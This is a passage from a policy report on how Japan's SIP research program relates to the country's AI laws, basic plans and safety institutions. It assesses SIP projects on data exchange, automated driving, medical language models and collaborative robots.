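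Parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025. The Act sets out general duties and provides for a national plan and a headquarters to lead AI policy, but it contains no new regulations or penalties. A Cabinet Office outline of the bill from December 2024 included the basic principle that the state should promote AI from basic research through to use in the economy and society. That is very close to SIP's purpose, but the Act does not mention SIP. Japanese laws of this type seldom name individual funding programs, so the omission means little by itself.

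The prime minister heads the AI Strategy Headquarters, and every cabinet minister is a member. In July 2025 Minoru Kiuchi, then the minister for science and technology policy, put a stronger central command at the top of his slides on the new system. Outside experts have less power in this system than over SIP, because an expert panel advises the headquarters, whereas the Governing Board decides SIP's budgets.

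Staffing has changed less. The AI policy office that produced an April 2026 paper on revising the AI plan is part of the Cabinet Office's science, technology and innovation secretariat, which also supports CSTI. Officials working on AI policy and on SIP therefore belong to the same organisation, though they answer to different bodies. This may not last, because under the second AI Basic Plan the government is to strengthen the headquarters' own staff and set up an AI and digital reform team in the Cabinet Secretariat, the office that directly assists the prime minister and cabinet.

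### Two AI Basic Plans without a task for SIP

The cabinet adopted the first AI Basic Plan on 23 December 2025. In it, the government warned that Japan was falling further behind in AI each year, even compared with smaller economies, as Jiji Press reported in *Japan Govt Adopts 1st Basic Plan on AI* (2025). In response, it planned to use AI more widely, starting with its own staff, and to build "reliable AI" from the high-quality data held by Japanese industry, hospitals and laboratories.

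The December 2025 draft of the plan mentions neither SIP nor Society 5.0, although it does mention the Social Principles. It also mentions other individual schemes, including a subsidy for small companies that adopt AI and the successor to the Fugaku supercomputer, so a general practice of leaving such schemes out does not explain SIP's absence. SIP research could still serve the plan, because the draft calls for AI in health care, disaster response, farming, education and infrastructure, all of which SIP works on.

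The cabinet approved a second plan on 14 July 2026, according to MLex's *Japan adopts second AI Basic Plan, targets agentic AI and sovereignty* (2026). It prioritizes "vertical AI", systems built for a particular industry or public service, and "physical AI", which controls robots and other machines. The July 2026 draft gives SIP no part in its measures for using, developing or governing AI. Instead, the headquarters is preparing its own strategy for vertical AI, with intensive support for 19 fields, including drug development and police work, according to Jiji Press's *Japan Govt to Support Vertical AI in 19 Strategic Fields* (2026).

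The draft assumes that public and private investment up to fiscal 2040 will reach 23.1 trillion yen for vertical AI and 10.5 trillion yen for physical AI. SIP's entire budget for fiscal 2026 is far smaller, at about 0.03 trillion yen. Japan also needs to catch up in robots. Slides from the Cabinet Office (内閣府, 2026) list nine prominent humanoids, none of them Japanese; five are American, three Chinese and one Norwegian.

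Under the draft of the second plan, the government will still follow the Social Principles but will also examine what form they should take in a society organised around AI. The draft describes several ways to keep people responsible. A person can take part directly in a task, supervise while AI carries it out, or control the decisions and use AI as a tool. The 2019 principle that people should decide how to use AI does not distinguish between these arrangements.

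### What the Integrated Innovation Strategy 2026 asks of SIP

On the same day as the second AI plan, the cabinet adopted the Integrated Innovation Strategy 2026, which puts the Seventh Basic Plan into effect for the next year or two. Ministers on the promotion council approved the strategy by circulating the papers, without a meeting (統合イノベーション戦略推進会議, 2026). In its summary, the Daiwa Institute of Research (大和総研, 2026) groups SIP with Moonshot and a program for economic security under the heading of strategic technologies.

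In the 10 July draft of CSTI's *諮問第54号「統合イノベーション戦略2026について」に対する答申（案）* (2026), the government commits to using SIP's third phase to "promote the social implementation of research themes" along the five lines the program already uses to measure progress. It also plans to identify long-term social problems for the next SIP and select candidate areas by the end of fiscal 2026.

The draft then covers 17 fields of technology. It places SIP's food theme under farming, its energy and circular-economy themes under energy, and its disaster and infrastructure themes under disaster prevention. SIP also has a theme on robots that work alongside people, but the program is not included in the section on AI and advanced robotics, which refers readers to the latest AI Basic Plan for AI measures. The draft gives Moonshot a clearer role by assigning two of its goals to this field, including Goal 3 on AI robots.

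CSTI still has some authority over AI. The draft makes it the command centre for six national strategic technologies, including AI and advanced robotics. In practice, CSTI now oversees AI as a field of research, while the headquarters decides what the government should do about AI. The draft does not specify which prevails if the two disagree.

CSTI will also have less to do with running SIP, in line with the Seventh Basic Plan. More than a fifth of the items before the Governing Board concerned evaluations, changes to research plans and other operational matters, raising concern that these were crowding out CSTI's policy work. The government therefore wants to minimize the board's operational role in SIP and BRIDGE before the next SIP starts.

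### Who handles AI safety

Responsibility for AI safety lies mainly outside SIP and CSTI. The table follows the division of work in the draft of the second plan.

| Body | Work on AI safety |
|---|---|
| AI Strategy Headquarters | Gathers information on incidents and test results, and prompts ministries to review their rules |
| Cabinet Office | Leads investigations under the Act and work on guidelines |
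| Japan AI Safety Institute | Tests AI models and writes technical guidance |
| Cabinet Secretariat | Leads defence against AI-enabled cyberattacks |
| National Police Agency | Leads work on crime and terrorism that use AI |
| Communications ministry | Leads support for technology that detects AI-generated content |
| Children and Families Agency | Leads protection of young people |

The Japan AI Safety Institute (AISI) opened in February 2024 at the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry. Japan had announced it the month after Britain and the United States set up their institutes. The AISI evaluates models but is not a regulator. In the draft of the first plan, the government promised to roughly double the AISI's staff at once, using the British institute's staff of more than 200 as a benchmark.

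Half a year later the government decided that AISI needed to grow further. AISI is now to write safety guidelines for AI agents, collect reports of weaknesses and incidents, help set international standards, and test powerful models for threats to national security. The ministries must also find a way to revise their rules based on its test results. Cyberattacks are a particular concern. According to Jiji Press's *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2026), the June draft was written with models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind.

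### Why the strategies keep changing

Ichikawa blames the repeated revisions up to 2022 on structural problems within the government. Only the communications and economy ministries have any expertise in AI, and theirs is limited. The Cabinet Office, which has to write strategy for the whole government, relies on officials on short-term transfers, mostly from those two ministries.

The government gives other reasons for the revisions. It presented the 2022 revision as a response to pandemics and disasters and to the need for wider use of AI. In 2026 it pointed to AI agents, which in half a year had moved from helping with documents toward making and carrying out decisions for organisations. It also noted that the gap in AI use and private investment between Japan and growing economies had widened up to 2025. The second AI Basic Plan is not a sign of failure, because the first already provided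 for a revision every year.

Its timing is harder to explain by technology alone. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi asked for additions on 19 December 2025, four days before the cabinet adopted the first plan. She said that AI was changing very fast, but the April 2026 paper quotes her asking for investment targets, regulatory reform, training and a data strategy. Officials could have included most of these in the first plan, with or without AI agents.

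Ichikawa's explanation and the government's are compatible. New technology explains why the content had to change, and a shortage of permanent experts could explain why each of the first three strategies came from a different council. A better test than counting revisions would be to compare how long officials stayed in the Cabinet Office's AI posts with how long their counterparts stayed elsewhere. In the second plan, the government promises more staff for the headquarters and more technical specialists for AISI, which gives Ichikawa's explanation some indirect support. Neither promise includes a minimum term for officials on loan from other ministries.

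## What SIP projects contributed to trustworthy and human-centric AI

If SIP shaped Japan's approach to AI, there should be evidence, such as a policy text that cites a project's results, people who worked on both a project and the policy, or a project output that became a standard, a rule or a lasting organisation. The SIP work must also predate the policy. Ministers adopted the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI on 29 March 2019, about a year after SIP's second phase began, when most of its AI projects had few results. Automated driving is the exception, because SIP had funded it since 2014.

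The original aims of the second phase had little to do with AI ethics. CSTI's list of themes and directors, *戦略的イノベーション創造プログラム(SIP)第2期の課題、PD*, gives international competition as the reason for both the AI theme and the driving theme. Its short descriptions of them mention neither fairness nor explanations of AI decisions.

### AI for care, teaching and customer service

Yuichiro Anzai, a computer scientist and former president of Keio University, led the theme on big data and AI-enabled cyberspace from fiscal 2018 to 2022. In his foreword to the theme's final report, NEDO's *ビッグデータ・AIを活用したサイバー空間基盤技術*, he argued that Japan could hardly overtake the United States and China by doing the same kind of AI research. He saw a better chance in attention to detail, which he considers a Japanese strength. The theme therefore concentrated on using AI to help people understand each other in work such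 as care, teaching and customer service.

Masaaki Mochimaru, who oversaw this part of the theme, used sushi to explain the idea. He said customers hardly mind whether a person or a machine shapes the rice in the kitchen, but they care a great deal whether a person or a conveyor belt brings the plate. He therefore argued that businesses should automate the back room and use AI to train and assist the staff whom customers meet.

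One result was a sensor from the company aba that distinguishes urine from stool. Care homes often take residents to the toilet at fixed hours, but aba's system uses meals and medication to predict when each resident will need to go, and rearranges the staff's work to match. KDDI, a telecoms company, developed a system that chats with older people and asks about their health in place of a care manager. This may reduce loneliness, but it fits less well with Anzai's idea of AI that supports contact between people.

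The theme's main numerical target was at least 20 practical applications that raised productivity by 10 percent or more. In *ビッグデータ・AIを活用したサイバー空間基盤技術*, his closing report to the Governing Board, Anzai (安西, 2023) gave the example of a community care platform with 2,850 paying facilities. However, the platform's maker was still planning to add SIP's AI functions to it, so the number mainly reflects the popularity of the existing platform.

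Mochimaru also learned that data from care and education are often too personal to publish. Where possible, the teams instead released trained models that other developers could adapt with a small amount of their own data. He thought wider sharing would require new rules and public agreement.

### How CADDE leaves data with its holders

The theme's other large project was a way for organisations to exchange data without putting it all in one central database. CADDE, short for Connector Architecture for Decentralized Data Exchange, links their separate systems through pieces of software called connectors. In outline, an exchange works like this:

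1. An organisation describes its data in a catalogue but keeps the data on its own system.
2. A user searches the catalogues to find out who holds what.
3. The connectors confirm the user's identity and check what the user may obtain under the contract.
4. The user receives the data through a standard interface, along with a record of where the data came from and how they have been edited.

The holder can therefore decide who gets which data and on what terms. This control weakens once a copy leaves the holder's system. A contract and an editing record can help expose misuse, but they can't physically stop it. CADDE also doesn't guarantee that an AI system trained on the data will be fair or accurate.

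Anzai reported that CADDE was moving into DATA-EX, a data exchange initiative of the Data Society Alliance, an industry association. He connected the work to the Sixth Basic Plan, the Digital Agency's data strategy and a government policy on digital services in the regions. These links are evidence of a role in data policy, but none of the three policies is about AI ethics.

Anzai is also the clearest example of someone who worked on both SIP and national AI policy, since he chaired the council that wrote the AI Technology Strategy of March 2017. The strategy came before the SIP theme, and NEDO lists it as part of the theme's policy background, along with PRISM and an economic package of December 2017. In this case, the influence ran mostly from the strategy to SIP.

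The theme scored 265.0 out of 315 points in the Cabinet Office's (内閣府) final evaluation of March 2023, the highest of the 12 themes, and received an A. The score is more informative than the grade, because all 12 themes fell within the range for an A, which the Cabinet Office centred on the average score. Reviewers wrote that the human interaction work and CADDE were beginning to produce world-class research. They considered CADDE close to practical operation but wanted to know what concrete benefits it would bring. Some of the human interaction projects were still far from everyday use. The reviewers also asked for a team of researchers and practitioners to examine laws that obstruct access to data.

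### Automated driving and the proof of safety

SIP's automated driving researchers believed that they had to earn public trust with evidence. The *SIP–Automated Driving for Universal Services Mid-Term Results Report* explains that a single accident could halt development. Developers therefore had to make their vehicles safe and also prove that they were safe.

Some situations are too dangerous to stage on a public road, so the researchers built a simulator for them. It models what cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) would detect in a given scene. The models have to match real sensors closely, because otherwise a vehicle that passes in the simulator could still fail on the road. Seigo Kuzumaki, the Toyota engineer who led the theme, also wanted to save companies work. In *Looking Back upon SIP-adus History*, he recalls that each company had to repeat many road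 tests to verify safety, which slowed development.

A simulator can only test situations that its designers have thought of, so the theme also included trials in real traffic, with 29 organisations taking part on public roads around Tokyo's waterfront. Their vehicles received information such as the timing of traffic lights. The participants reported how accurate and useful this information was, and also checked the safety of their own vehicles. A large joint test ride planned for the Tokyo Olympics never took place.

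The third part of the work dealt with public acceptance. The researchers ran a large survey every year and estimated how many accidents automated driving could prevent. They also tested services with local people. In the village of Kamikoani in northern Japan, a seven-seat golf cart followed a guide cable along the road, with volunteers as crew. The trials led to a regular service at the end of 2019.

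Acceptance is an imperfect measure of trustworthiness, since people can accept an unsafe vehicle or reject a safe one. SIP-adus aimed to give the public a "correct understanding" of the technology and explain both its advantages and disadvantages. At the end of the phase, however, the Cabinet Office's reviewers thought the strategy for building acceptance was still inadequate.

This theme produced more lasting results than the others. Mapping companies and carmakers agreed on which road features every automated car needs mapped, and in 2017 they founded a joint company to map them. It has sold maps of about 30,000 km of expressway since 2018, and Honda, Nissan and Toyota have used them in their cars. A subsidiary of the IT company BIPROGY sells the simulator.

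The theme's effect on the law is harder to establish. In April 2018 the Cabinet Secretariat published an outline of legal changes for automated driving, which led to revisions of two road laws. In March 2021 Honda put the world's first Level 3 car on sale, which drives itself under certain conditions but requires the driver to take over when asked. Kuzumaki writes that SIP's research and the government's roadmaps advanced together. The dates support this, because the first phase had been running for almost four years when the outline appeared. But he was describing his own program, and he doesn't trace any particular legal requirement to a SIP result.

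For 2022, the researchers aimed to get their work on how automated vehicles should show people outside what they are about to do into the standards of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The reviewers warned that the traffic light technology would be usable only in Japan if other countries did not adopt it.

Tateo Arimoto of the National Graduate Institute for Policy Studies makes a bolder claim than Kuzumaki in the same final report. The theme's first international workshop, in November 2014, described an inclusive society that combines individual happiness with economic development. That was more than a year before Society 5.0 entered government policy, and Arimoto sees the same vision in the Sixth Basic Plan of 2021. The early date counts in SIP's favour, but Arimoto also describes a worldwide shift toward such goals from around 2010, so the government could have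 found them elsewhere.

### From the AI Hospital to a Japanese medical model

SIP's second phase also had a medical theme, the AI Hospital, with unusually human-centred targets. One was to double the time doctors and patients spend looking at each other, by having AI write the notes during a consultation. Another was for half of the medical staff to feel that their workload was considerably lighter. The reviewers judged that the theme had met its goals, but they doubted whether its AI platform could succeed as a business. They also called for legal reform on health data, including patients' role when their records go to third parties.

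After ChatGPT appeared, the government put money for generative AI into the fiscal 2023 supplementary budget, and the third phase's healthcare theme received it. The National Center for Global Health and Medicine (NCGM), which managed the theme, invited proposals between 22 February and 22 March 2024. NCGM's *「統合型ヘルスケアシステムの構築における生成AIの活用」公募要項* (2024) offered the following amounts:

| Work | Planned funding (billion yen) | Planned projects |
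|---|---|---|
| Medical language models | 10 to 12 | 1 to 3 |
| Models that also handle images and other data | 5 to 7 | 1 to 3 |
| Applications and development tools | About 1 | 3 to 5 |

The total was more than half of SIP's regular budget for all its themes that year. The teams had to finish their research by March 2025, the end of fiscal 2024.

NCGM argued that dependence on foreign AI would be a problem for Japanese industry and for patients because medical data are so sensitive. It required applicants to use computing facilities in Japan. Applicants proposing a service for the general public also had to explain its guardrails, or limits on what the AI can produce. These had to cover harmful content in general and ethical problems specific to the service.

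The program's ambitions soon became more modest. In the call, NCGM suggested that a model might write more accurate reports on medical images than radiologists do. By October 2024, the healthcare theme's research plan instead gave the example of reducing radiologists' workload and, "if possible", improving accuracy. The plan also acknowledged that generative AI can produce false statements (hallucinations). A notice of the same date confirmed that the generative AI projects had been added to the theme.

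Ryozo Nagai, the program director, presented the results in July 2025. The largest language model has 172 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The National Institute of Informatics (NII) and the University of Tokyo made it by giving an open Japanese model further medical training. Models in the series scored in the 70 percent range on questions from Japan's medical licensing exam, about the usual pass mark. They did better than other models of around 70 billion parameters when given no sample answers, and about as well when given three. Nagai's slides date this comparison to March 2025.

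The result shows that a Japanese team can build a competitive open model for medicine. But the comparison covered only open models, and an exam can't show whether doctors can safely rely on the model's answers. Another funded language model, from Sakura Internet, has about 70 billion parameters and builds on a foreign model, so the program did not entirely end Japan's dependence on foreign AI.

Other teams worked with images. One team planned to train two models on heart scans and treatment records from about 3,000 cases. One model would draft a standard report from a scan, and the other would predict the likely outcome of treatment.

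The main safeguards are in the design of a 10-petabyte shared data platform. Hospitals and other providers set conditions when they register data, and developers may use the data only under those conditions. The same applies to the finished models, and the platform records their origins. A board is to oversee proper use, while doctors, lawyers, ethicists and computer scientists advise on privacy and copyright. As with CADDE, the emphasis is on control over data. The platform is also meant to support research on reducing hallucinations.

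On 28 May 2026, after the theme's midterm evaluation, Nagai proposed a reorganisation. He wanted to combine parts of two projects into a new one on a practical Japanese medical language model, trained on many Japanese patients' cases. Kazuma Kobayashi of NII would lead it without an open call, because it continued the existing teams' work. This avoids a delay but prevents other teams from offering a different approach. Nagai also planned to merge two projects on personal health records and set up a team to help bring all the results into use.

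### Rules for robots that work alongside people

The third-phase theme on human-collaborative robotics is meant to produce rules as well as robots. NEDO's *Overview* describes robots that would give older people, carers and parents more independence. By fiscal 2025 the theme's leaders planned to form an association of robot-related companies, insurers and construction firms to help establish private insurance and rules that promote the introduction of robots.

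Insurance could improve safety, because an insurer has to estimate how often a robot will injure someone and determine who should pay. However, rules that promote robots differ from safety rules, and NEDO gives no limits on how fast or how forcefully a robot may move near people. Its numerical targets are for the systems to be in use at more than ten places by fiscal 2027 and more than 30 by about fiscal 2033.

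### How strong the evidence of influence is

| Theme | Link to policy texts | Overlap of people | Lasting output | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace | Director links CADDE to data policies | Anzai chaired the 2017 AI strategy council | CADDE, moving into DATA-EX | Began after the 2017 strategy |
| Automated driving | Director links research to road law revisions | Ministry officials sat on the theme's committees | Map company and simulator | First phase began before the legal changes |
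| Medical generative AI | SIP not mentioned in the draft of the first AI Basic Plan (2025) | None known | Models and data platform, still in development | First results before the first AI Basic Plan |
| Human-collaborative robotics | SIP not mentioned in the draft of the first AI Basic Plan (2025) | None known | Association and rules, both planned | Main targets fall in fiscal 2027 and later |

Of the SIP projects, automated driving is the most likely to have shaped policy, but only for vehicles. The evidence that the medical work influenced policy is that SIP's medical teams were already trying to build "reliable AI" before the first AI Basic Plan called for it. But the medical work and the plan may simply reflect the same worry about depending on foreign AI.

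### What SIP has hardly studied

SIP's work on trust concerns particular uses, such as whether a car's sensors detect a pedestrian or whether a hospital can control its data. Little of it addresses alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend, in general-purpose models. Neither NEDO's report on the cyberspace theme nor the healthcare plan lists alignment as a separate subject. The work on guardrails and hallucinations is closely related, but it covers only medical uses.

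Between 2018 and 2020, researchers in Anzai's theme studied how AI systems belonging to different organisations could negotiate mutually beneficial terms even when their owners' interests conflict. They worked on common protocols and negotiation methods for manufacturing supply chains and health care. This problem is related to alignment, but the researchers assumed that AI systems act for their owners, which alignment researchers treat as an open question.

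The third phase of SIP might have addressed trustworthy and human-centric AI more fully if the Cabinet Office had kept the candidate theme on the safe use of AI and data.
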